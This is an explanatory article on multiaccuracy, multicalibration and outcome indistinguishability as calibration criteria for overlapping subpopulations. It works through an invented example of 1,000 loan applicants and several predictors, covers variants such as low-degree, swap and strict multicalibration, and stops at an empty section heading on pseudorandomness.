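# Multiaccuracy, Multicalibration and Outcome Indistinguishability as Calibration Requirements for Subpopulations

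## Predicted probabilities, groups and calibration

Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are criteria for judging algorithms that assign probabilities to events in people's lives, such as a borrower repaying a loan, a patient surviving five years or a defendant reoffending. Such an algorithm can be right on average over a whole population and still be consistently wrong about an identifiable part of it. The criteria limit such errors for many, possibly overlapping, groups at once. Computer scientists proposed them between 2017 and 2020, building on older ideas from weather forecasting, fairness research and cryptography.

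### Predictors and true probabilities

A predictor is a function that gives each individual a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A lender's predictor might take an applicant's income, employment and borrowing history and return 0.7, a 70% chance of repayment. The lender later learns only whether that applicant repaid, which researchers record as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Either result is compatible with 0.7, and the lender can't make the same loan a hundred times to count how often it is repaid. Rothblum's *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* (2023) starts from the difficulty that many of the events for which people want probabilities happen only once.

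Researchers define a correct prediction by supposing that each individual has a true probability, written p*. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe p* as the probability that Nature assigns to the person's outcome, and they allow Nature to be deterministic, so p* may be 0 or 1 for everybody. Nobody observes p*, and outcomes alone cannot show whether Nature is deterministic. If 200 out of 250 similar borrowers repay, each may have had a 0.8 chance of repaying, or 200 may have been certain to repay and 50 certain to default.

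*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) ties p* more closely to the data by defining it as the probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm. Under this definition, 0.8 is the right figure for each of the 250 if nothing on file separates them. The criteria mostly don't require settling whether individual probabilities exist in any deeper sense, because they compare predictions with p* only on average over many people, and a sample of outcomes is enough to estimate an average.

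The example throughout is an invented population of 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, half have steady employment and half work casually, which makes four cells of 250. Everyone in a cell has the same true probability of repaying.

| Cell | Applicants | True probability of repaying | Expected number who repay | Predictor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-steady | 250 | 0.8 | 200 | 0.8 |
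| A-casual | 250 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4 |
| B-steady | 250 | 0.6 | 150 | 0.4 |
| B-casual | 250 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.4 |

Lists of predictions follow the order of the table, so p* is (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and predictor 1 is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). In each of groups A and B, 250 of the 500 applicants repay, a rate of 0.5.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the people given a prediction of 0.7 have the outcome, about 20% of those given 0.2 do, and so on for every prediction it makes. People who receive the same prediction, or predictions in the same narrow bin, form a score level, and calibration must hold at each score level separately. If y is the outcome and p(x) is the prediction for individual x, perfect calibration means that the average outcome among people with prediction v is v, or E[y | p(x) = v] = v, for every value v that occurs.

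Predictor 1 meets this condition exactly at both of its score levels. The 250 A-steady applicants get 0.8, and the lender can expect 200 of them, or 80%, to repay. The other 750 applicants get 0.4, and the lender can expect 50 + 150 + 100 = 300 of them, or 40%, to repay.

Calibration is appealing in practice because people can act on calibrated predictions as they stand. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is q, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9 × q without it, so carrying it is better when q exceeds 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same threshold to it, as if it were the true probability.

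A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative. As Gopalan and Hu point out, a predictor that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated, and so is p*. A B-steady loan applicant gets 0.5 from the constant predictor, 0.4 from predictor 1 and 0.6 from p*. All three predictors are calibrated despite giving different values, because each one averages that applicant with a different set of people.

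Calibration comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists also call it reliability. American forecasters were already routinely issuing rain probabilities when Dawid gave a formal account of it in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid saw it as an advantage that this check needs no "true" probability of rain for any given day. He also compared average forecasts with the frequency of rain on test sets of days, which could be chosen by almost any rule that used only information from before each day. Later forecasting theorists required calibration on many such sets at once, such as odd-numbered days or days after forty days of rain. Dwork and colleagues regard this requirement as the counterpart of multicalibration for endless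 sequences of forecasts. Calibration entered the computer-science debate on fairness in 2016, through a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. The news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Critics of the report replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) turned that reply into a formal condition, calibration within groups, and proved that, except in special cases, it conflicts with conditions of the kind behind ProPublica's complaint.

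### Groups and tolerance

Predictor 1 shows why it helps to check groups separately. In group A, half the applicants get a prediction of 0.8 and half get 0.4, so the average is 0.6. In group B, everyone gets 0.4. The repayment rate is 0.5 in both groups, so on average Predictor 1 overestimates repayment by ten percentage points in A and underestimates it by the same amount in B. These errors cancel across the whole population because the groups are the same size.

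The problem occurs at the lower score level, where applicants from A and B all have a prediction of 0.4, but those from A repay at a rate of 0.2 and those from B at 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who notices such a difference has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently according to their group. A lender who does not notice it, and lends to everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5, will approve all the A-steady applicants and nobody from B. Using p*, the same lender would also approve the 250 B-steady applicants, who repay at a rate of 0.6.

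If a group is small, its errors barely change the population average, even when no opposite errors offset them. Gopalan and Hu imagine a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the whole population but gives wrong probabilities to the few patients who share a certain medical history. If these patients were 2% of the population and the predictor overstated each one's risk by 0.3, the average predicted risk would rise by only 0.006.

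Concern about such errors predates machine learning. In the years around the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether admissions and employment tests discriminated. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary called a test biased for members of a subgroup if predictions made from it were consistently too high or too low for them. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of such bias against black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to get. By Cleary's standard, predictor 1 is biased for both A and B.

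The groups in these older debates were few and broad, so calibration within them could miss differences among their members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a lender like the one above. A learning algorithm optimized for the lender's returns may mostly learn to distinguish good risks from bad in the population at large, and may assign one low probability to every member of a disadvantaged community. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is calibrated within the community, but the lender still turns away members who would have repaid.

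The constant prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has the same defect. It is calibrated over all 1,000 applicants, within A and within B, even though A-steady applicants repay four times as often as A-casual ones. Checking calibration within steady and casual workers too would reveal this, since steady workers repay at a rate of 0.7 and casual workers at 0.3.

A group is any part of the population that someone can pick out from the data on individuals, and the group class, written C, is the set of groups for which a criterion must hold. Groups can overlap. An A-steady applicant belongs both to A and to the steady workers, and C can contain both groups and their intersection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have in mind very large classes, such as every group defined by some combination of four attributes, whether or not these include race or sex. They don't include all possible groups, because a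 predictor that was right about every subset of people, down to single individuals, would have to equal p*, and no small sample of outcomes contains enough information to find p*.

The tolerance, usually written α, is the largest error that a criterion permits. For a group average, the average prediction and the average of p* over the group must differ by at most α. Predictor 1's average prediction is off by 0.1 on each of A and B, so it passes this check at a tolerance of 0.1 and fails at 0.05.

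Some tolerance is unavoidable because checkers see outcomes, not probabilities. Even if each of the 250 A-steady applicants had exactly a 0.8 chance of repaying, independently of the others, the number who repaid would typically differ from 200 by about six. An observed rate anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85 would not be surprising. The uncertainty is greater for smaller groups, and calibration makes the groups smaller by dividing each one into score levels.

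### The three criteria

A predictor is multiaccurate if, in every group of the class, its average prediction matches the average outcome up to the tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multiaccuracy in 2017 under the name multi-AE, where AE stands for "accurate in expectation". Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) used the current name in *Multiaccuracy*. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) note in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that constructions of multiaccurate predictors first appeared in 2009, in complexity theory work unrelated to fairness.

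Multicalibration requires that, in every group in the class, people with prediction v have the outcome at rate v, up to the tolerance. It is the main subject of the 2017 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, published at a machine-learning conference in 2018.

Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a chosen family can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the predictor's probabilities. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in a November 2020 paper, which they presented at a theoretical computer science conference in 2021.

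## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration: averages or rates at each score

Multiaccuracy requires the average score in each group to match the group's outcome rate, and multicalibration requires the two to match at every score within the group. A predictor can therefore be multiaccurate even if, within a group, the outcome is less common among people with high scores than among people with low scores.

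### Exact definitions

Let S stand for any group in C. A predictor p is exactly multiaccurate on C if, for every S,

E[p(x) | x in S] = E[y | x in S].

It is exactly multicalibrated on C if, for every S and every score v that occurs in S,

E[y | x in S, p(x) = v] = v.

Members of S with score v have an average prediction of v, so the multicalibration condition is the multiaccuracy condition applied to just those members. Multicalibration on C therefore amounts to multiaccuracy on the intersection of every group in C with every score level. With three groups and two scores, the lender compares up to six pairs of averages instead of three.

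These smaller sets depend on the predictor. If the lender revises some predictions, applicants move from one score level to another, which changes the sets on which the averages must agree. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say this dependence causes the main technical difficulties in learning a multicalibrated predictor.

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy on the same class. To prove it, let w(v) be the share of S's members who have the score v. The average outcome in S is the average of the rates at its score levels, weighted by these shares:

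E[y | x in S] = Σ w(v) · E[y | x in S, p(x) = v] = Σ w(v) · v = E[p(x) | x in S].

The middle step uses multicalibration to replace each rate with v. Multiaccuracy does not imply multicalibration, because errors at different score levels can cancel in the average.

### Four predictors for the same applicants

Let C contain three groups of loan applicants: everyone, A and B. The true probabilities of repayment are (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) for A-steady, A-casual, B-steady and B-casual, and the repayment rate is 0.5 in all three groups. Predictor 1, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), is calibrated over everyone but is not multiaccurate, because its average prediction is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

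Predictor 2 is (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), which is p* with the two cells of each group exchanged. Its average is 0.5 in A, in B and overall, so it is exactly multiaccurate. But the A-casual applicants, whose prediction is 0.8, repay at a rate of 0.2, and those with a prediction of 0.2 repay at a rate of 0.8. A lender who approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5 will lend to the 500 casual workers and can expect 150 to repay. With p*, the same rule selects the 500 steady workers, of whom 350 should repay.

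Predictor 3 is (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), so it depends only on employment. It is calibrated over everyone, because steady workers repay at an overall rate of 0.7 and casual workers at 0.3. It is also multiaccurate, because the average prediction and the repayment rate are both 0.5 in both groups, A and B. But it isn't multicalibrated, because applicants with a prediction of 0.7 repay at 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and those with a prediction of 0.3 repay at 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B. These errors are all 0.1 in size, and they cancel when the lender pools A and B at one score or pools both scores within one group.

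Predictor 4 always predicts 0.5. It is calibrated within everyone, A and B, so it is exactly multicalibrated on C. It does not distinguish steady from casual workers, and multicalibration on C does not require it to, because no group in C separates them.

Suppose the lender adds steady workers and casual workers to C, making five groups. Predictor 4 now fails even multiaccuracy, because its average for steady workers is 0.5 and they repay at a rate of 0.7. Among predictors that give everyone in a cell the same score, only p* is exactly multicalibrated on the five groups. For example, calibration within A requires a score of 0.8 for A-steady applicants if they have their own score, or 0.5 if they share one with A-casual applicants. Calibration within the steady workers requires 0.8 if they have their own score, or 0.7 if they share one with B-steady applicants. Only 0.8 satisfies both groups.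 The same reasoning gives 0.2 for A-casual (0.2 or 0.5 within A, 0.2 or 0.3 within the casual workers), 0.6 for B-steady and 0.4 for B-casual.

Multicalibration determines all four probabilities here, even though none of the four cells is a group in C. Multiaccuracy on the same five groups does not determine them, because adding any number t to the true probabilities of A-steady and B-casual and subtracting it from the other two leaves every group's average unchanged. Predictor 3 is the case t = −0.1, so it remains multiaccurate after the lender adds the new groups. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) describes this freedom geometrically. If predictors are vectors, exact multiaccuracy means that p and p* have the same projection onto the space spanned by the groups in C, so p may differ from p* in any direction orthogonal to that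 space.

| Predictor | Predictions | Calibrated over everyone | Multiaccurate on everyone, A, B | Multicalibrated on everyone, A, B | Multiaccurate on all five groups | Multicalibrated on all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
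| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| p* | (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Multicalibration is stronger than multiaccuracy only when both are applied to the same class of groups. Predictor 4 is multicalibrated on three groups but not multiaccurate on five, while predictor 3 is multiaccurate on the five but not multicalibrated on the three. A claim that a predictor is multicalibrated therefore means little unless the reader knows which groups it covers.

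### Why averages are too weak and a few groups too coarse

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues motivate multicalibration with two small examples. In one, everybody in a group has a true probability of 1/2, and a predictor gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is right, but the predictor separates people with the same true probability into two categories, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call arguably discriminatory. Calibration within the group rules out this predictor, because it would require everyone with a prediction of 1 to have the outcome.

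Their other example has the opposite defect. Half of a group is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and the predictor gives everyone 1/2. Like predictor 4, it is calibrated within the group but treats the two halves alike, and a check on a few broad groups would miss this. If the half certain to have the outcome is a group in the class, the predictor has to give the people in it accurate predictions.

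Moving from averages to score levels deals with false distinctions, like those of predictor 2, and a richer class deals with missing ones, like those of predictor 4. But the class needs a limit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have neglected a pattern in the data, or these people may have been lucky. The auditor can nearly always find such a set, because the people who repaid did better, as a set, than any prediction short of certainty. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore hold the algorithm responsible for every set that someone could have picked out efficiently from the data beforehand, and for no others.

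### Tolerances and weights

In the group form of multiaccuracy, the tolerance α applies once per group, to the average. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition of multicalibration, a checker may set aside up to a fraction α of each group, and among the remaining members, the average of p* at each score v must be within α of v.

The exemption exists because some scores may belong to very few people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues sort predictions into bins of width λ and ignore any bin that holds less than a share αλ of the group. If α and λ are both 0.1, a checker ignores bins with fewer than 5 of the 500 applicants in A. There are ten bins, so the exemption covers fewer than 50 applicants in total.

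The exemption also means that a predictor multicalibrated to within α is only guaranteed to be multiaccurate to within 2α. The average prediction over the checked members is off by at most α, and the exempt members, whose predictions may be completely wrong, can add another α.

Most later papers use a weighted form. A function c takes the value 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and a predictor is multiaccurate to within α if, for every c in the class,

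|E[c(x)(p(x) − y)]| ≤ α.

The expectation is now over the whole population, so it equals the group's error times the group's share. Predictor 1 is off by 0.1 on A, which is half the population, so its weighted error is 0.05. A fixed tolerance therefore allows larger errors on small groups in the weighted form than in the group form.

The weighted form of multicalibration takes the same expectation at each score level, ignores its sign and then averages over the scores:

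E over v of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α.

For group A, predictor 2 has a weighted multiaccuracy error of 0 and a weighted multicalibration error of 0.3. For predictor 3, the errors are 0 and 0.05. In this weighted form, multicalibration implies multiaccuracy at the same tolerance, because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values.

The function c can also take values between −1 and 1, so it can represent partial membership or a more general test. Kim and colleagues write multiaccuracy without the absolute value, as E[c(x)(p(x) − y)] ≤ α. They include both a group's function and its negative in the class so that the condition limits both overestimates and underestimates.

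They also prove that multiaccuracy limits classification errors in a group if the class contains a good enough test. They assume that a person's data determine the outcome. Suppose the group makes up a share γ of the population, and the test differs on average by at most τ from a function that is −1 for members with the outcome, 1 for members without it and 0 for everyone else. If a predictor is multiaccurate to within α, rounding its predictions to 0 or 1 misclassifies at most a share 2(α + τ)/γ of the group. For a group that is 20% of the population, with α and τ both 0.005, this bound is 10%. The guarantee requires a test that already nearly separates members with the outcome from those without it. In the loan example, A and B provide no such test, so predictor 2 can be multiaccurate on them and still rank the applicants in reverse.

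### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Researchers have defined several criteria between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, mainly because multicalibration is resource-intensive to achieve. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines multiaccuracy on the class with ordinary calibration over the whole population. Predictor 3 satisfies it exactly. Predictor 2 fails because it is not calibrated, and predictor 1 fails because it is not multiaccurate.

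Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, measure a predictor's error as the larger of its multiaccuracy error and its calibration error. The calibration error is the average gap between a score and the outcome rate among the people who have it. For predictor 2, this gap is 0.6 in the two cells of A and 0.2 in the two cells of B, so its calibrated multiaccuracy error is the average, 0.4, even though its averages over the groups are perfect. A multicalibrated predictor also satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, provided that the whole population is one of the groups.

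Calibrated multiaccuracy does not guarantee calibration within each group. A lender using predictor 3 can trust a score of 0.7 for applicants in general and the average score in A, but not a score of 0.7 for applicants from A. Calibrated multiaccuracy still suffices for several tasks for which researchers had previously relied on multicalibration. Lu and colleagues proved in November 2026 that it also takes fewer samples to learn than multicalibration does.

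### Low-degree multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill the space between the two original criteria with a whole series of conditions. They start from the formula

|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α,

which must hold for every c in the class and every function w in a second collection. The function w gives more weight to some scores than to others. If w is always 1, the formula is multiaccuracy. If w is 1 on one narrow interval of scores and 0 elsewhere, and the collection contains such a function for every interval, the result is multicalibration in its full form. Degree-k multicalibration lies in between. Its weights are the powers of the score from 0 up to k − 1, so degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and degree 2 adds the requirement that E[c(x) · p(x) · (y − p(x))] be close to 0.

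On group A, predictor 2 has an error of +0.6 at the score 0.2 and −0.6 at the score 0.8. Unweighted, these errors cancel. Multiplying each error by its score gives 0.12 and −0.48, which average to −0.18, so predictor 2 fails at degree 2.

Degree 2 rules out overconfidence within groups. Suppose the condition holds exactly, and take all averages over one group. Then the average of p(x)² equals the average of p(x)p*(x). Expanding (p(x) − p*(x))² and substituting shows that its average equals the average of p*(x)² minus the average of p(x)². This difference cannot be negative, so the average of p(x)² is at most the average of p*(x)². Since p and p* also have the same mean in the group, the predictions vary no more than the true probabilities do. If everyone in the group has the same true probability, they must all get the same prediction.

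Gopalan, Kim and colleagues illustrate overconfidence with a population in which half the people have a 70% chance of the outcome and half have a 30% chance. A predictor that assigns 1 to the first half and 0 to the second has the right average, 0.5, so it passes a multiaccuracy check on the whole population. But the average of its squared predictions is 0.5, while the average for the squared true probabilities is 0.29, and degree 2 does not permit the predictor's average to be higher.

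Degree-2 multicalibration still allows errors at single scores. Suppose the only group is the whole population, which is split equally among the scores 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with outcome rates of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.85. The errors (outcome rate minus score) are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. They sum to 0, both unweighted and when weighted by the scores (0.025 − 0.1 + 0.075), so the predictor is exactly degree-2 multicalibrated. Yet people with a score of 0.5 have the outcome less often than people with a score of 0.25. Degree 3 excludes this predictor because it also weights the errors by the square of the score.

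Higher degrees approach what the same paper calls smooth multicalibration, where w can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the score. Under the full version, tiny changes to a predictor can destroy calibration, and the smooth version avoids this problem. If the lender changes predictor 4 to give steady workers 0.501 and casual workers 0.499, the predictions barely change, but applicants with a score of 0.501 now repay at a rate of 0.7, and the ordinary calibration error rises from 0 to 0.199. The error under the smooth definition is only about 0.0002, because a smooth w must give two scores this close nearly the same weight.

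Full multicalibration implies the smooth version only if the full version holds to a much tighter tolerance. For example, checking twenty score intervals of width 0.05 guarantees smooth multicalibration to within 0.1 only if the weighted error on each interval is at most 0.0025. Smooth multicalibration in turn implies degree-k multicalibration with a tolerance at most k − 1 times as large, so the tolerance does not grow at degree 2.

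### Swap and strict multicalibration

Two versions are stronger than ordinary multicalibration, and they matter only when there is a tolerance. The weighted definition fixes a group and averages its errors over all the scores. A group may therefore have a large error at one score if its errors elsewhere are small, and a different group may have a large error at each score. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, close this gap by choosing the worst group separately at each score and only then averaging:

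E over v of max over c of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| ≤ α.

They call this swap multicalibration, after swap regret in the theory of repeated decisions. Low swap regret requires a learner to do well even when judged only on the rounds where it made a particular choice.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, independently defined strict multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be multiaccurate on most of its score levels, each considered separately. They found a case where an ordinarily multicalibrated predictor violates multiaccuracy on essentially every level.

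A small version of their case has 100 people in ten rows of ten. One person in row 1 has the outcome, two in row 2, and so on up to all ten in row 10. The predictor gives everyone their row's true rate, so it is calibrated over the population. The class contains one group per row, the people in that row who have the outcome. The group from row 5 has five members, each with a prediction of 0.5. Because they are only 5% of the population, their weighted error is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. No other group has a larger error, so this is the ordinary error. Each group has the largest error at its own score, so the swap error is the sum of all ten groups' errors, which is 0.165. With more and longer rows, the ordinary error tends to 0 and the swap error to 1/6.

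The group form would expose all of these groups except the one from row 10 if it didn't exempt small groups, but in practice it has to. Dwork, Lin and colleagues consider such behaviour clearly undesirable in a predictor whose multicalibration is supposed to certify that it is fair.

Rounding the predictions fixes the problem but loosens the error bound. For yes-or-no outcomes, Dwork, Lin and colleagues show that a predictor with an ordinary error of ε² becomes strictly multicalibrated to within 4ε after suitable rounding, when ε is small. For example, an ordinary error of 0.0001 would give a strict error of at most 0.04. In practice, strict multicalibration often requires no extra work. The standard algorithms check for violations one score level at a time, and both papers observe that they already produce strictly multicalibrated predictors.

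Swap and strict multicalibration are essentially the same when a person either belongs to a group or does not. They differ when c takes a range of values. Swap multicalibration then requires only that c be uncorrelated with the prediction errors at a typical score, whereas strict multicalibration compares the entire joint distribution of c and the outcome with the one the predictor implies.

### The order of strength

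For a fixed class that includes everyone, the implications are as follows, with some loss of tolerance at several of the steps:

- swap or strict multicalibration → multicalibration → smooth multicalibration → degree-k multicalibration → degree-2 multicalibration → multiaccuracy
- multicalibration → calibrated multiaccuracy → multiaccuracy

Casacuberta and colleagues simplify this to three tiers, with multicalibration at the top, calibrated multiaccuracy in the middle and multiaccuracy at the bottom. They also put swap multicalibration in the top tier because it is about as hard to achieve as ordinary multicalibration.

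Neither calibrated multiaccuracy nor degree-2 multicalibration implies the other. Predictor 3 satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, but its errors on A are +0.1 at the score 0.7 and −0.1 at the score 0.3. Multiplied by the scores, these errors average 0.02, and degree-2 multicalibration requires 0. The predictor for the population with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 satisfies degree-2 multicalibration but is not calibrated.

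## Outcome indistinguishability: the requirement put as a test

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration compare averages, one group at a time. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) instead limits how well any test in a chosen family can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor. Dwork and colleagues proved that OI amounts to multiaccuracy if the tests have no access to the predictions, and to multicalibration if they do.

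### Real and simulated outcomes

Pick a loan applicant x at random. In the real case, the outcome is y, what the applicant actually did. In the simulated case, it is ỹ, the result of tossing a coin that gives 1 with probability p(x). A distinguisher D looks at the applicant and the outcome and either accepts, which counts as 1, or rejects. Its advantage is

|Pr[D(x, y) = 1] − Pr[D(x, ỹ) = 1]|.

A predictor is outcome indistinguishable to within ε if no distinguisher in the family has an advantage above ε.

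Suppose a distinguisher accepts anyone who is in A and repaid, and the predictor is predictor 1, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Of the 1,000 applicants, 250 are in A and can be expected to repay, so the distinguisher accepts 0.25 of real cases. Simulation with predictor 1 produces 250 × 0.8 + 250 × 0.4 = 300 such applicants on average, so the distinguisher accepts 0.30 of simulated cases. Its advantage is the difference, 0.05.

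In forecasting theory, a good forecaster should pass a test, and a higher pass rate is better. Outcome indistinguishability instead requires a distinguisher to accept simulated outcomes about as often as real ones, and Dwork and colleagues give an example where a higher acceptance rate is worse. Their distinguisher estimates the outcome rates in two groups and rejects with a probability equal to the gap between them. Steady and casual workers repay at rates of 0.7 and 0.3, so on a large sample it accepts real outcomes about 60% of the time. Predictor 4 gives everyone 0.5, so its simulated outcomes show almost no gap, and it fails because the distinguisher accepts them nearly always rather than about 60% of the time.

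That distinguisher needs many people at once, whereas the basic definition allows only one. If the family is rich enough, a limit of ε on single-person advantages also limits the advantage from a larger sample. The proof replaces real outcomes with simulated ones, one person at a time, and each replacement changes the acceptance rate by at most ε. If ε is 0.001, a distinguisher given 100 people has an advantage of at most 0.1.

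The levels of OI differ in how much access the distinguisher has to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board checking a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. At the lowest level, no-access OI, the board receives patients' files with real or simulated outcomes but no predictions. At the next level, sample-access OI, each file also includes the program's prediction for that patient. The third level lets the board query the program about other patients, and the fourth lets it read the program's code.

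### From groups to tests and back

To get multiaccuracy from no-access OI, turn each group S into the test "in S and outcome 1". On real cases, this test's acceptance rate is the group's share of the population times its outcome rate. On simulated cases, it is the same share times the group's average prediction. The advantage is therefore

Pr[x in S] · |E[y | x in S] − E[p(x) | x in S]|.

Dividing the advantage by the group's share gives the error in the group's average. For predictor 1 and group A, 0.05 divided by 0.5 is 0.1, the same as the overestimate found by comparing averages.

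This division is where small groups make the requirement stricter. If every group has a share of at least γ, an advantage of at most αγ guarantees multiaccuracy to within α. With α at 0.05 and a smallest group of 2%, the tests may have an advantage of only 0.001. (The theorem as Dwork and colleagues print it has the condition on γ the wrong way round, but their proof uses it in this form.)

For the opposite direction, let D be any deterministic no-access distinguisher. Let S₁ be the set of people it accepts when their outcome is 1, and S₀ the set it accepts when their outcome is 0. Its acceptance rate is the probability that a person is in S₁ and has outcome 1, plus the probability that a person is in S₀ and has outcome 0. If the average prediction is right to within ε/2 in both sets, each of these probabilities differs by at most ε/2 between real and simulated cases, so D's advantage is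 at most ε.

Suppose D accepts steady workers who repaid and casual workers who defaulted. S₁ is then the steady workers and S₀ the casual ones. D accepts 0.7 of real cases, because 70% of steady workers repay and 70% of casual workers default. Predictor 2, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), gives steady workers an average repayment probability of 0.3 and casual workers an average of 0.7, so D accepts only 0.3 of simulated cases. The advantage is 0.4, the sum of each group's error of 0.4 multiplied by its share of 0.5.

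The two directions fit together exactly in the weighted form of multiaccuracy. Define c(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0), which is 1 for people D accepts only with outcome 1, −1 for people it accepts only with outcome 0, and 0 for people whose outcome makes no difference. The advantage of D equals

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]|,

which is the weighted multiaccuracy error for c. The factors of γ and 2 arise only because the group form measures each error relative to the group's size.

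The translation also keeps the tests about as simple as the groups. Anyone who can check membership of S can run the corresponding test. In the other direction, running D once with each outcome shows whether a person belongs to each of S₁ and S₀. Translating S into a test and back gives S and the empty set.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of groups. Predictor 3, (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3), is multiaccurate on everyone, A, B, steady workers and casual workers, so the tests for these five groups all have an advantage of 0. But a test that accepts applicants who repaid and are either A-steady or B-casual accepts 0.30 of real cases and 0.25 of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05. If the family had such a test for every subset, only predictors close to p* would pass, as before.

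### Tests that see the prediction

The test "in A and repaid" has an advantage of 0 against predictor 3, since it accepts 0.25 of both real and simulated cases. A sample-access distinguisher can accept only people in A who scored 0.7 and repaid. The A applicants with this score are the A-steady applicants, who make up a quarter of the population and repay at a rate of 0.8, so the test accepts 0.200 of real cases and 0.175 of simulated ones. Dividing the advantage, 0.025, by the group's share of the population, 0.25, gives a calibration error of 0.1.

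The proof for multicalibration follows the same steps, with a separate test for each group and score. Dwork and colleagues first round the predictions to m possible scores to keep the number of tests finite. Because multicalibration exempts score levels with less than α/m of the group, each remaining level contains at least αγ/m of the population. An advantage of at most α times that share, or α²γ/m, therefore keeps the error on every remaining level within α.

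This is much tighter than αγ. If α is 0.1, there are ten scores and the smallest group is half the population, the permitted advantage is 0.0005, or 5 applicants in 10,000. For multiaccuracy with the same α and γ, it is 0.05, or 500 applicants in 10,000.

In the other direction, a distinguisher yields one set for each pair of outcome and score, or 2m sets. Suppose the predictor is multicalibrated on these sets to within α. For each of the two outcomes, the score levels that the definition covers add at most α to the distinguisher's advantage, and the levels it exempts add at most α more. The total is at most 4α, so multicalibration to within ε/4 guarantees sample-access OI to within ε.

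A single distinguisher can also combine errors that would cancel in an average. Suppose it accepts people in A who scored 0.7 and repaid, or scored 0.3 and defaulted. With predictor 3, it accepts 0.40 of real cases and 0.35 of simulated ones. Its advantage of 0.05 equals predictor 3's weighted multicalibration error on A, because the distinguisher switches from accepting repayments to accepting defaults where the predictor's error changes sign.

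Dwork, Lin and colleagues build this freedom into their definitions. They compare the joint distribution of group membership, outcome and prediction in real cases with that in simulated cases. The distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage that any test could have in telling them apart using these three items. For predictor 3 and the division into A and B, the distance is 0.1. If the tests may not use the prediction, it is 0.

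Dwork and colleagues also considered comparing p with p* directly, by giving the distinguisher a real outcome together with either p*(x) or p(x). They found that one simple test makes this requirement too strict. The test rejects with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the stated probability. If Nature is deterministic, p* always equals the outcome, so the test never rejects it. The test then rejects p at a rate equal to the average distance between p and p*, so only a near-copy of p* can pass. Nobody could run this test in practice, since it needs p*.

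### Roots in pseudorandomness

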